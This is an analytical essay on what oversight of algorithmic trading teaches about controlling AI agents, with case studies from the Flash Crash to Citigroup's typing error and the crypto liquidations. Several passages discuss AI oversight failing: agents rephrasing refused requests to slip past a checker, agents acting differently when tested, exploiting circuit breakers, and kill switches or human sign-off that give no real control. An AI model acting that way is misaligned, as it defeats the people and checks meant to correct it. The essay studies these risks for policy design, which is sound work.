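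A financial score can leave out something important even to the firm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, describes an AI system that must earn the highest return it can while keeping its "value-at-risk" under a limit. Value-at-risk is the loss that a firm expects to exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred, and it does not reflect how bad those rare days are. A strategy that gains $1,000 on 199 days out of 200 and loses $1 million on the other would look safe by this measure, yet it loses about $4,000 a day on average. The system could find such a strategy without intending to deceive anyone.

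The more serious objection is that profit measures the firm's interest, not the market's. Yadav (2016) points out in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* that disrupting a market can be a rational way to trade in it. A program may send and cancel huge batches of orders to find the best prices, or to keep rivals from the front of the queue. This saves the firm money and raises costs for everybody else. In the multitask model, keeping the market orderly is the unmeasured task, and a firm that selects programs by profit has a reason to neglect it. The single measurable objective therefore helps a firm notice that its program has stopped working but does little to protect anyone else.

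Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose restricting what the agent may do when tasks are hard to measure. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during working hours, because the commission gives her a reason to return to selling. A bureaucrat on a fixed salary has no such incentive and needs stricter rules. The same reasoning suggests that the vaguer an AI agent's objective is, the narrower its permissions should be. In practice, though, people are tempted to give an agent broad permissions because its goal is broad.

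### Exact limits and fallible judgements

Software can enforce a size limit by comparing two numbers. If the limit is 10,000 shares, it rejects an order for 10,001 every time, and nobody has to decide whether the order was wise. There is no such number for whether an email is harmful, so a person or a second AI model has to read it and judge, and either will sometimes be wrong.

Small error rates add up quickly when agents take many actions. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A checker that catches 90% of those 100 harmful actions lets 10 through each day, or 3,650 a year. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day alongside the 90 real ones. Reviewing them all at a minute each would take 21 people working eight-hour days. These figures are invented, but even a checker that catches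 99% of the harmful actions would let one through each day.

The calculation also assumes that an agent attempts each harmful action only once, but an agent may rephrase a refused request and try again. If the checker's errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts gets past it. In trading, an oversized order would fail all ten times, and splitting it up doesn't get round the broker's credit limit.

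Exact checks still miss some harmful orders, such as a spoofer's, but an exact limit caps the damage. A program that can only buy shares, under a $1 million limit, can lose at most $1 million. The harm from the ten emails that got past the checker has no such cap. They might all just be rude replies, or one might have the customer database attached.

### Who keeps the gate

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they might have prevented but did not commit or chiefly gain from. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A company needs an auditor's signature to sell shares to the public, so an auditor can stop a fraudulent sale by refusing to sign. Authorities can then threaten a few auditors, who have reputations and assets to lose, with liability instead of pursuing every dishonest company.

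Gatekeeping works only if the gatekeeper can detect the wrong and block it, and the wrongdoer cannot go elsewhere. A broker under the SEC's market access rule meets all three conditions when an order is too large. The broker could also block a customer's spoofing orders, but often can't recognise them.

Each possible gatekeeper for a general AI agent has a weakness. A bank can block a payment to a known fraudster, but it cannot tell a foolish purchase from a sensible one, and it never sees the agent's emails. The company that supplies the model may see much more of what the agent is doing, but if it becomes too strict, customers can switch to a model that runs on their own machines.

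A gatekeeper also needs an incentive to stop people. Yadav notes that exchanges earn fees and prestige from the trading firms they supervise, which gives them a reason to go easy on important customers and avoid embarrassing halts. In a later article, *Oversight Failure in Securities Markets*, Yadav (2019) argues that today's markets no longer fit the classic picture of an exchange that brings traders together, gathers information and shuts out troublemakers. Trading is now spread over many exchanges and "dark pools", private venues that do not display their orders. According to a university press release on Newswise, her view is that this fragmentation weakens each venue's incentive to police its traders. She proposes a fund, paid for by the venues, to compensate investors when supervision fails.

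This objection applies mainly to policing that requires discretion. An exchange that investigates a profitable customer bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit. Price bands work better when trading is split among many exchanges, because they bind every exchange alike. A chokepoint therefore seems more reliable when the gatekeeper has little to decide, which is again more likely when a machine can measure the actions being controlled.

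### The limits of liability

A firm that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, but it cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, because he loses everything in both cases.

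For example, suppose a precaution costs $4,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It is worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. A rich firm that bears the whole loss will take it. A firm with only $30,000 to lose saves just 5% of that, or $1,500, so it will not. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, the firm gains from the precaution only if it has more than $80,000 to lose. Under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it was careless, taking the precaution removes the liability altogether. The firm then compares $4,000 with 10% of its assets, so it gains if it has more than $40,000. Shavell proves more generally that negligence gives a poor firm a stronger reason to take care, although a very poor firm ignores both rules.

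None of the remedies Shavell considers is complete. Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay for the risk through its premium, but if the insurer cannot observe how careful the firm is, a fully insured firm may take no care. A minimum asset requirement keeps out judgment-proof firms, but also some that could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause. The law can extend liability to a richer party that controls the firm. Regulators can prescribe precautions if they know which ones are needed. Shavell suspects that a combination would work best.

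Stock trading has such a combination. US brokers must hold a minimum amount of capital, they are responsible for the orders their customers send, and the SEC prescribes the checks they must run on those orders. Brokers can also lose their licence. A small firm with a profitable future may fear this more than a lawsuit, since a ban ends the business even if the firm has little money to pay damages.

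Even so, Yadav argues in a 2016 article that liability works badly in trading. Errors can spread across exchanges in seconds, before anyone can intervene, so a firm can cause losses far greater than it could pay. In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, a small British trader who worked from his parents' house, over his part in the Flash Crash. Yadav, like many others, doubts that he could have caused it alone. But if someone in his position does contribute to a crash of that size, a legal system that relies on damages can do little about it.

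She finds that each of the usual legal standards fits badly. Fraud and manipulation require intent, which is fairly easy to prove against a spoofer whose code shows the plan. Intent is much harder to prove when a program pursues a lawful strategy by disruptive means, particularly if most of its competitors do the same. Negligence requires a standard of reasonable care, but programmers have to guess how the market will behave, and some of their guesses will be wrong however careful they are. A lenient standard encourages risky trading, while a strict one still leaves the small, reasonable errors that can set off large losses. Strict liability avoids arguments about fault, but it would make firms liable for many unpredictable errors, enforcement might become arbitrary, and the largest losses would still exceed what the firm could pay.

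Her own proposals would change the structure of the market instead. Exchanges would help pay for losses that a trading firm cannot cover, which would give them more reason to supervise the firm. Slightly slower trading would also give them more time to contain an error.

If Yadav is right, automated trading cannot have become tolerable mainly because liable, licensed firms pay for their mistakes. It probably matters more that a regulator can order these firms to install controls before anything goes wrong, inspect the controls, and close firms that lack them. A new liability statute that only let victims sue an AI agent's owner would not give a regulator these powers.

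Liability also has to influence an AI agent through people. A human trader who breaches a limit risks dismissal or prosecution. As Brunnermeier observes, an AI system has no career or reputation to protect and responds to its objective, its training and its constraints. The threat of a penalty can affect what the agent does only if it leads someone to change one of these three.

### When correction can replace approval

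Approving actions beforehand takes effort every time, while correcting them afterwards takes effort only when one goes wrong. But the harm from an error grows until somebody notices it, so the choice between approval and correction depends heavily on how quickly and clearly errors show up.

Suppose a program takes 10,000 actions a day and each review costs $1. Reviewing every action for 100 days then costs $1 million. Without review, a fault appears about once in those 100 days and does $1,000 of damage an hour until somebody stops it. If staff stop it within an hour, going without review costs at most $1,000. Reviewing every action is cheaper only if the fault goes unnoticed for more than 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

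In trading, fast measurement usually keeps the delay at the short end of this range. The feedback is also fairly unambiguous, since a position of 50,000 shares is plainly a mistake if the firm wanted 5,000. A bad promise to a customer takes longer to find, and even then people can disagree about whether the agent, the customer or the company's policy was at fault.

Fast feedback is not enough if even the first error is unacceptable. The calculation assumes that money can make up for the damage, which is roughly true when someone overpays for a share but not when a medical record is leaked. A single trading loss can also be too large for a firm to survive, so even in trading, correcting errors depends on limits that keep each one small.

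Another option is to approve the system once instead of approving each action, as regulators do with drugs. Brunnermeier explains that this suits drugs because a drug stays the same after its trial, doesn't adapt its behaviour to pass, and has a limited set of effects to test. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors used it safely for seven decades before anyone explained how it worked. An AI agent changes with each update, may behave differently when it detects a test, and can do more things as it becomes more capable. Brunnermeier concludes that any approval of an AI product has to be provisional and open to withdrawal. A trading program falls between a drug and an AI agent, because it may adapt, but a firm can freeze its code and it has few kinds of action to test.

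### Brunnermeier's asymmetric understanding

In August 2026, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier presented a paper whose central idea is "asymmetric understanding". This idea is a reason to think that AI agents differ from trading programs more than the five features suggest.

Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one party knows a fact the other doesn't. The seller of a used car knows the gearbox is failing and the buyer doesn't, but both know what a gearbox is, so the buyer can ask for an inspection or a warranty. Much of finance consists of similar arrangements, such as audits, credit ratings and disclosure rules. They all depend on people being able to describe the hidden fact in terms both sides understand.

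Brunnermeier defines understanding relative to a question. Someone understands a matter if learning more correct detail about how it works would not change their answer beyond some tolerance. Doctors understood aspirin well enough to prescribe it before they knew its chemistry, because learning the chemistry did not change the prescription. Understanding between two parties is asymmetric when the first can reliably anticipate how the second will respond, but the second's best picture of the first is systematically wrong. An AI agent that has learned from a vast amount of human writing might predict a regulator well while the regulator misreads the agent.

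He illustrates this with a game of Go played in March 2016 between Lee Sedol, a Korean champion, and AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind. Professional commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but it later helped win the game. The program had evaluated the position better than the experts, whose own concepts led them to misjudge the move. An erratic program that nobody can predict would not qualify, because it would not understand anything either.

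This is why he denies that delegation to an AI agent is just more sophisticated algorithmic trading, or a new version of the problem of employees who shirk. An employer who can't see how hard an employee works can still audit the results and understand them. With an AI agent, the decision rule itself is hidden. Training produced it and nobody wrote it, so an auditor may be unable to interpret the agent's records. Asking the agent for its reasons helps only partly, since its explanation is another output of the same system and may not describe what caused the decision. If people can't fully specify the agent's goals or check them from outside, they may never discover that the goals are wrong.

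Brunnermeier sometimes claims more than his example supports. He writes early on that the human side cannot interpret the agent's rule "even in principle", but the commentators did come to understand move 37, and he accepts that the asymmetry then disappeared. He also says explainability is a matter of degree. Most of his argument requires only the weaker claim that people may not understand an agent's decision in time to act on it.

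He also says that trading agents could exploit the usual safeguards. Circuit breakers have helped to contain flash crashes, but an agent that understands how they work could, for instance, trigger a halt to freeze out a rival or take a position ahead of the auction that reopens trading.

He calls kill switches "partly an illusion" because a switch might work mechanically, but nobody would dare to use it. Automated market makers, firms that constantly offer to buy and sell, provide most of the trading on which other people rely. If a regulator suddenly switched them off, investors would lose the trades that protected them against price falls, clearing houses and lenders would demand more cash, and few buyers would be left. He compares this with shutting down electronic payments in an economy that has nearly stopped using cash. This objection is separate from the one that a kill switch can't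 recall completed trades or sent emails. It would also apply to a general agent once a company had dismissed the staff who used to do the agent's work.

One fallback is to require a person to authorise large or unusual actions. Brunnermeier argues that if the threshold is too high, the agent acts unchecked when it matters most, and if it is too low, people approve everything without reading it. He thinks a deeper problem would remain even with a well-chosen threshold, because a person who cannot understand an action approves it blindly. Her signature establishes who is to blame, so the requirement restores liability but not control. A company using AI agents of any kind could therefore adopt human approval, satisfy its lawyers and be no safer.

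Brunnermeier's main remedy is to segment markets. One venue would handle slow, simple orders, and another would handle fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, people could still trade on the slow one, and a regulator could let essential business move there. This would make a kill switch for the fast venue a credible threat. The slow venue would also keep human traders in practice, and the fallback depends on them. He compares this design to the watertight compartments in a ship and accepts that it would make trading less efficient in normal times.

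Segmentation would reverse a long-standing policy. Yadav describes how US regulators have worked since the 1970s to join competing exchanges into one national system, in which traders quickly remove price differences between them. If traders could still do this across the two venues, a panic in the fast one would reach the slow one almost at once. Otherwise, the same share might have two prices for hours. Keeping AI out of the slow venue would also be difficult, because a person can take an AI's advice and type in the order. Segmentation may be easier outside markets, since a hospital or support desk can keep some staff who do the work by hand.

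Brunnermeier presents all this as preparation for a bad outcome, not a forecast. He calls his policy suggestions "speculative" and his scenarios "extreme", and he thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

### A possible sixth condition

If he is right, the list of five features is incomplete. People may have been able to stop reviewing each order partly because they could understand the rule that produced it. A program that buys when a price falls below its recent average may lose money, but anyone who reads the code can see why it bought.

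Trading programs that learn are a test of this, because nobody writes their rules either. One common design, Q-learning, estimates how well each action works in each situation and revises those estimates by trial and error. Brunnermeier counts a Q-learning trader as an AI agent when it acts with delegated authority. His distinction between rules that people wrote and rules that software learned therefore divides algorithmic trading itself. Machine learning in high-frequency trading is not new, and Yadav's 2016 article cites a chapter on it from 2013.

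The main automatic controls work on these programs without change. A broker's software rejects a $4 million order under a $1 million limit whether the order came from three lines of code or from a neural network. In Brunnermeier's terms, the limit lets the broker understand the program well enough to answer one question, which is how much it can spend today. The broker needs no further detail about the program's reasoning to answer that question, because the program has a narrow action space and its orders pass through a chokepoint.

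Understanding matters more for the controls that depend on people. Staff who receive an alert have to decide whether the program is malfunctioning or responding sensibly to news. Traders who might buy during a crash want to know why the price is falling, and Brunnermeier expects them to hold back if they can't find out. Yadav notes that investigators who suspect manipulation can ask for a program's code and look in it for a plan to manipulate. A learning program's code may contain no such plan, even if the program has learned to spoof.

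The case of the two booksellers showed that being able to read each rule was never sufficient for oversight. It does seem to have helped in trading, mainly with diagnosis and investigation, while limits provided the rest of the oversight. With a general AI agent, understanding how it makes decisions matters more relative to limits, because limits address fewer of its owner's concerns. A spending cap restricts how much a purchasing agent can spend this month, but not whether it will mislead a supplier to get a discount, which depends on how it makes decisions.

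## What market failures and less regulated markets show

Market failures and less regulated markets can substitute for experiments that nobody can run, such as removing the brokers from a stock exchange for a month to see whether trading still works. When something goes wrong in a regulated market, investigators can often work out what stopped it, and so which of the five features the remedy relied on. Other markets lack one or more of these features, but the programs in them still pursue profit and can do little except trade.

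### The Flash Crash

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because investors feared that Greece would default on its debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, and it trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

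The company's program aimed only to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed what followed in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints much of the report's summary.

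The target created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next was to sell about 900. High-frequency firms probably bought the first batches. But these firms seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them, so they soon sold again, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more. This trading brought in almost no new demand, but it raised the volume the program was measuring, so the program sold faster.

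Orders to buy the E-Mini had totaled nearly $6 billion that morning. By 2:45 they had shrunk to about $58 million, and the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at CME paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

Nobody stopped the fund's program, which sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards, while prices were climbing. The market absorbed more selling in less time once buyers had returned. The five-second pause was too short for a person to reconsider a position, so most of the new buying probably came from other programs.

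CME Group, which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery because the futures stopped falling at that moment, while the share market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. But the regulators' timeline shows that SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades on share exchanges, began to recover soon after the E-Mini without a pause of its own, presumably because traders who exploit price differences link the two. Many individual shares did keep falling. Even so, the E-Mini's price had been falling faster and faster and turned within seconds of the pause, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

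The trouble in individual shares came partly from the trading firms' own safeguards. Many firms had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. The staff wondered whether the price data was wrong, whether exchanges would later cancel one side of their trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, and others left the market.

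In some shares, the only orders left were stub quotes, which dealers had posted at absurd prices to satisfy a rule that they always offer to buy and sell. Shares in well-known companies traded for a cent, or for $100,000. According to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, none of the market-wide circuit breakers had tripped. There was not yet a common rule for pausing trading in single shares.

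Each firm's safeguard, which stopped the machine and put a person in charge, made sense on its own. But when many firms did this at once, they removed the buyers everyone else relied on, much as Brunnermeier fears a regulator's kill switch would. CME's pause had the opposite effect because it stopped buyers and sellers together.

People helped to end this part of the crash. By about 3 p.m. staff had checked their data, firms had returned to the market and most prices were back to normal. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024), an article warning of an AI-driven crash, credits the whole recovery to human intervention. That explanation fits the recovery in individual shares fairly well, but it leaves out the automatic pause that came before the recovery in futures.

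After the close, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel every trade at a price 60% or more away from the 2:40 price, more than 20,000 trades in all. The sale of a $40 share was therefore cancelled if the price was $16, but not if it was $17. Cancellation was practical because every exchange took part and the trades had not yet settled. But the possibility of cancellation had also done some harm during the crash, because some firms held back from trading when they didn't know which trades would be cancelled. A firm that buys at $15 and sells at $18 loses its profit, and owes somebody shares, if the exchange cancels only the purchase.

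Regulators published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) within two weeks of the crash, but the full account came out on 30 September, nearly five months after the event. The Fiscal Times blames the delay on regulators having to request data from the exchanges, since the Consolidated Audit Trail did not yet exist. The lack of a common record made the crash harder to understand but didn't prolong it, since prices had recovered before any investigator could have read one.

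### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, across 349 stocks.

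The trader did check the total, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the FCA fined the bank. But the feed that supplied the index price was down, and the software had used −1 as the price instead. It therefore multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader pressed a single button that overrode all the warnings traders were allowed to override. A final box showed the true value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

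Per-decision review had taken place, in other words. A qualified person looked at the order before it took effect, with the correct figure on the screen, and approved a sale more than 3,000 times too large. Automatic limits and a late cancellation stopped nearly all of it:

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
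| The trading system refused some orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders that had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled what was still open | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The bank sold shares before the cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks were crude. They rejected an order in any one stock if it exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares, and $2 billion was 34 times the size of the whole basket the trader intended. But they stopped more than half of the mistaken order, because they simply compared its size with a fixed limit and nobody could override them.

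The slow pace of the remaining trades also helped. Citigroup's software was set to spread the sales over the day, so after 14 minutes it had sold only $1.4 billion. At 9:07 the trader checked the desk's overall risk and saw an $800 million bet that shares would fall, when there should have been a bet of about $1 billion that they would rise. The $800 million figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10.

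A person therefore both caused and ended the incident. A look at the total position revealed the problem after 711 warnings had not, which suggests that people may oversee a fast system better by watching its overall effect than by approving its actions. But watching can also fail. The software raised 284 alerts within six seconds, but the team that normally handled them was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate them. Staff on that desk spent part of the crash phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. Another monitoring team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

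The FCA found that one more limit would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but there was none in London. The $444 billion basket exceeded New York's $4 billion limit, so with that limit in London, the software would have cancelled all 349 orders. Citigroup added a basket limit in London 11 days after the error.

Citigroup had also weakened a software control that suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far after an order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years.

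The error cost Citigroup $48 million in the market, and one broad European index fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). Citigroup's London subsidiary was licensed and clearly liable, yet it went nine years without a limit that the bank's New York desk used. Liability gave the bank a reason to install the limit, but the bank also had to notice that it was missing.

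Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 after a faulty software update activated old code that flooded the market with unintended orders. The SEC found that the firm had lacked adequate pre-trade controls, which the market access rule already required.

### Exchanges without the broker's check

Nobody can run an experiment that varies only whether orders are checked, but US share trading before the market access rule came fairly close. The research firm Aite Group estimated in 2009 that naked access, in which customers' orders reached exchanges unchecked, accounted for 38% of US share trading. Checked and unchecked orders went to the same exchanges, for the same shares, with the same settlement period, objective and action space. A licensed broker was responsible for both, at least formally.

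Naked access worked on most days, and when the SEC justified the rule in 2010, it could cite costly errors but no catastrophe that such access had clearly caused. One example was Southwest Securities, a Texas broker that lost $6.3 million in 2009 after another firm trading through it far exceeded its credit limit. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but the broker did not react in time, and the trading continued until the close.

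This is weak evidence that the broker's check was not what made unreviewed trading tolerable, because the check mainly guards against rare disasters. If an error large enough to ruin a broker happened once in 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in five years would still be about 77%. The customers with naked access were also mostly professional firms with their own money at stake, and many ran their own checks. A broker that gave the same access to careless customers might have fared much worse.

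Comparing the years before and after the rule doesn't show whether it made trading safer. Within about three years of the Flash Crash, regulators also introduced trading pauses for single shares, then price bands, and clearer criteria for cancelling trades. If US share trading became safer, any of these changes could be the reason.

### A halt that stopped only part of the market

Currency trading is spread over many electronic platforms, and banks also deal directly with one another and with their customers. Most large dealers are licensed and answer to regulators, and currency-trading programs have about as narrow a range of actions as share-trading programs, but the market has no single point that every trade must pass through.

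CME, whose pause preceded the recovery in 2010, also runs a market in sterling futures. That market and Thomson Reuters Matching, a platform for dealers, each handle perhaps 5–10% of sterling trading in normal times. These figures come from *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), a study by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own.

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, heavy selling pushed the pound from $1.26 to about $1.25 in eight seconds. Trading was still orderly. At 00:07:15 the speed of the fall triggered a ten-second pause on CME. Trading continued on the other platforms, and the pound fell faster. It reached $1.20 within 19 seconds, by which time several platforms had run out of orders to buy sterling. Seven seconds later it touched $1.1491, almost 9% below its starting price. CME halted trading twice more in the next few minutes.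 By about 00:20 the pound had recovered to around 2% below its earlier level.

The BIS thinks the halts may have made matters worse. Some automated dealers use CME's price to set their own and use its futures to offset their risk. Suppose such a dealer has just bought £5 million from a customer. It would usually sell sterling futures on CME at once, so that a further fall in the pound costs it nothing. With CME halted, the dealer keeps the risk and is less sure what the pound is worth. It will offer customers a worse price or stop trading.

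However, the BIS could not separate the effect of the first pause from that of the sharp fall that triggered it. The case for CME's pause in 2010 has the same problem. Exchanges pause trading when prices are moving violently, so whatever prices do next will look like a result of the pause.

There were several other problems that night. Banks that had sold currency options needed to sell sterling as it fell, to limit their losses. Those sales and customers' standing orders to sell could have totalled about £3.5 billion, while total trading on CME and Reuters during those ten minutes was little over £2 billion. The staff on duty in Asia had less experience of sterling and lower risk limits than their colleagues in London. According to the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, banks and other dealers amplified the fall by leaving the market, and more than a year later nobody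 knew what had started it.

CME used a similar mechanism in both pauses, but the 2010 pause stopped all trading in the falling contract, while the 2016 pause stopped perhaps a tenth of sterling trading and deprived the remaining traders of information. After the Flash Crash, CME Group (2010) had argued that share markets were too fragmented and needed uniform price limits. The BIS suggests that partial halts may also have worsened a fall in share prices on 24 August 2015, so a market's circuit breakers do not necessarily work together.

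The aftermath was also harder to sort out in currency markets. There was no combined record of trades, so the BIS relied mainly on anonymous data from two platforms. No authority could cancel trades across the whole market, and some banks cancelled trades or changed their prices by private agreement. Some contracts pay out if the pound touches a certain level, so dealers needed to know how low it had fallen, but they hesitated to agree on a figure in case doing so broke competition law.

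On the other hand, no major institution lost much money, and hardly any of the disruption spread to other markets. Some firms told the BIS that they had revised their risk limits after the Swiss franc jumped in January 2015. A market without a common chokepoint can apparently survive a flash crash if its firms have enough capital and limit their own exposure.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

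Crypto markets have fewer of these features than currency markets. They have many exchanges and no shared circuit breaker, and some operate without a licence in the countries where their customers live. Settlement on a blockchain, the public ledger that records who owns each coin, takes seconds or minutes, and usually nobody can reverse it.

On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The main US share session had just closed, so most share investors had a weekend to think about it, but crypto exchanges trade around the clock.

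Many crypto traders borrow most of the money they bet. With a $1,000 deposit, a trader can hold $10,000 of bitcoin futures, and a 10% fall in the price wipes out the deposit. Shortly before that point, the exchange's software sells the futures without waiting for the trader to add more money. This is called liquidation. The forced sale pushes the price down a little further, which can wipe out the next trader's deposit.

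Within a day, exchanges liquidated roughly $19 billion of positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. When forced sales did not cover the losses, some exchanges also closed other traders' profitable positions. A trader who owned bitcoin and had bet on a fall in its price as a hedge could lose that hedge during the crash.

The lack of a common price hurt some holders of USDe, a token designed to stay worth a dollar. It stayed fairly close to that on most markets, but on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, it briefly fell to about 65 cents. Binance valued customers' deposits at its own market price, so a customer who had deposited $10,000 of USDe appeared to have only $6,500. Its software liquidated the positions of some customers whose deposits had hardly lost value elsewhere. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

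A trade on Binance is an entry in the company's own books, and Binance could have cancelled it much as a stock exchange would, so irreversible settlement does not explain all of this. No outside rule set out when Binance should cancel a trade or how much it should pay. Reversing a trade is much harder on exchanges that settle on a blockchain.

The speed at which the crypto exchanges enforced their demands for deposits probably did more harm. A stock market's clearing house collects margin from brokers, which have capital and can give a customer a few hours to pay. The crypto exchanges valued each customer's position continuously and acted on the result at once. This protects the exchange, since few customers end up owing it money, but it also means that a falling price triggers immediate selling, even when the price is wrong, as it was with USDe. Fast measurement supports nearly all the controls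 on trading, but here it made the market less stable because nothing slowed the response.

### Who answers for Ooki DAO

The Ooki DAO case concerns liability rather than a crash. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on how a piece of software should work. In 2021 the US company bZeroX transferred control of its software for making leveraged bets on crypto prices to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO. The founders suggested that this would protect the business from regulators, since there would be no company left to pursue.

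In September 2022 the CFTC fined bZeroX and its two founders $250,000 for offering this kind of trading without registration, and sued the DAO separately. Because the DAO had no office or directors, the CFTC delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. A federal judge accepted this and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a legal category that also covers some clubs. Nobody came to court to defend it. In June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

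A court can therefore hold somebody responsible even when the founders have tried to make sure nobody is. In a separate case, customers who lost money when a hacker stole from the platform sued the people who had voted with tokens. In 2023 a judge let the claim proceed on the theory that these people were partners, each of whom could be liable for the whole loss. One CFTC commissioner objected to her own agency's approach because it made people liable simply for voting.

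But a judgment against Ooki DAO is a poor replacement for a licensed broker. The CFTC won only after nine months, and by default. The DAO had no capital reserved to pay victims, no chief executive to certify its controls each year, and no compliance officer for regulators to contact. The PRA could order Citigroup to submit to an outside expert's review within three months of the error. A court can also order a DAO to change its software, but there may be nobody to give the order to.

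### What the comparison supports

In every case, the trading programs traded for profit or on someone's instructions, and they could do little besides send, change and cancel orders. The cases differ mainly in the other three features.

| Case | What was missing or weak | What ended the damage | Who bore the losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flash Crash, futures | Depth of buying; all five features were present | A five-second pause on the only exchange for the contract | Mostly traders who sold near the bottom |
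| Flash Crash, single shares | A common pause for single shares | Firms checked their data and returned | Investors whose trades fell short of the cancellation threshold |
| Citigroup, 2022 | A limit on the whole basket | Hard blocks, suspensions and the trader's cancellation | Citigroup, and investors who sold during the dip |
| Naked access, before 2011 | The broker's check | Exchange alerts or the end of the day | Usually the broker or its customer |
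| Sterling, 2016 | A chokepoint for the whole market | Forced selling ran out and dealers returned | Those who traded near the low; no major institution lost much |
| Crypto, October 2025 | A common chokepoint, time to respond and, on some exchanges, a licence | Forced selling ran out | Traders, some of whom Binance compensated |
| Ooki DAO | A licensed firm | A court order, nine months after the CFTC sued | Customers, after the hack |

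A chokepoint seems to have helped most when it covered everything that was moving. CME's pause did so for the E-Mini but not for sterling. Citigroup's limits covered one desk's trading, but the limit on each stock missed what a limit on the basket would have caught. A company that wants to contain its own AI agent should therefore check whether all the agent's actions pass through the control, since a control that stops only some of them may push the problem elsewhere. The sterling case also shows that a market can cope without a chokepoint, at least when the participants have capital and their own limits.

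The evidence on settlement favours delay more than speed. Exchanges could cancel trades cleanly in 2010 because no money had moved, and Citigroup's trader could cancel $24.6 billion of orders because the software was working through them slowly. In crypto, collecting losses immediately made the crash worse. In the regulated cases, it helped that people could see a mistake quickly and still had time to undo it.

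Liability did not stop any of these events while they were happening. Beforehand, it gave firms a reason to install limits, and afterwards it determined who paid and whom a regulator could order to make changes. The Citigroup case shows that this incentive can be unreliable, and the Ooki DAO case shows that little oversight remains when a regulator can only sue.

Relying on a single measurable objective has worked less well than its reputation suggests. The fund's program in 2010 hit its numerical target while the price collapsed. Automated dealers may also stop trading when their losses pass a set limit, and the BIS describes how one dealer's withdrawal can lead others to withdraw when dealers watch one another. Each firm used its profit and loss to decide when to protect itself, and in a crash that often meant leaving the market when other firms needed to trade.

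The action space was narrow in every case, so the comparison can show that a narrow action space was not enough to prevent trouble, but not whether one is necessary. Every automatic control that worked relied on the narrow action space, by measuring dollars, shares or price changes. There is no market with a broad action space for comparison.

There are also few cases compared with what they would have to explain. Five features, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, and these cases cover about five. Crypto markets differ from stock markets in several of these features at once, and they also have far more borrowing, more amateur traders and assets that are harder to value. Any of these differences could account for the size of the liquidations.

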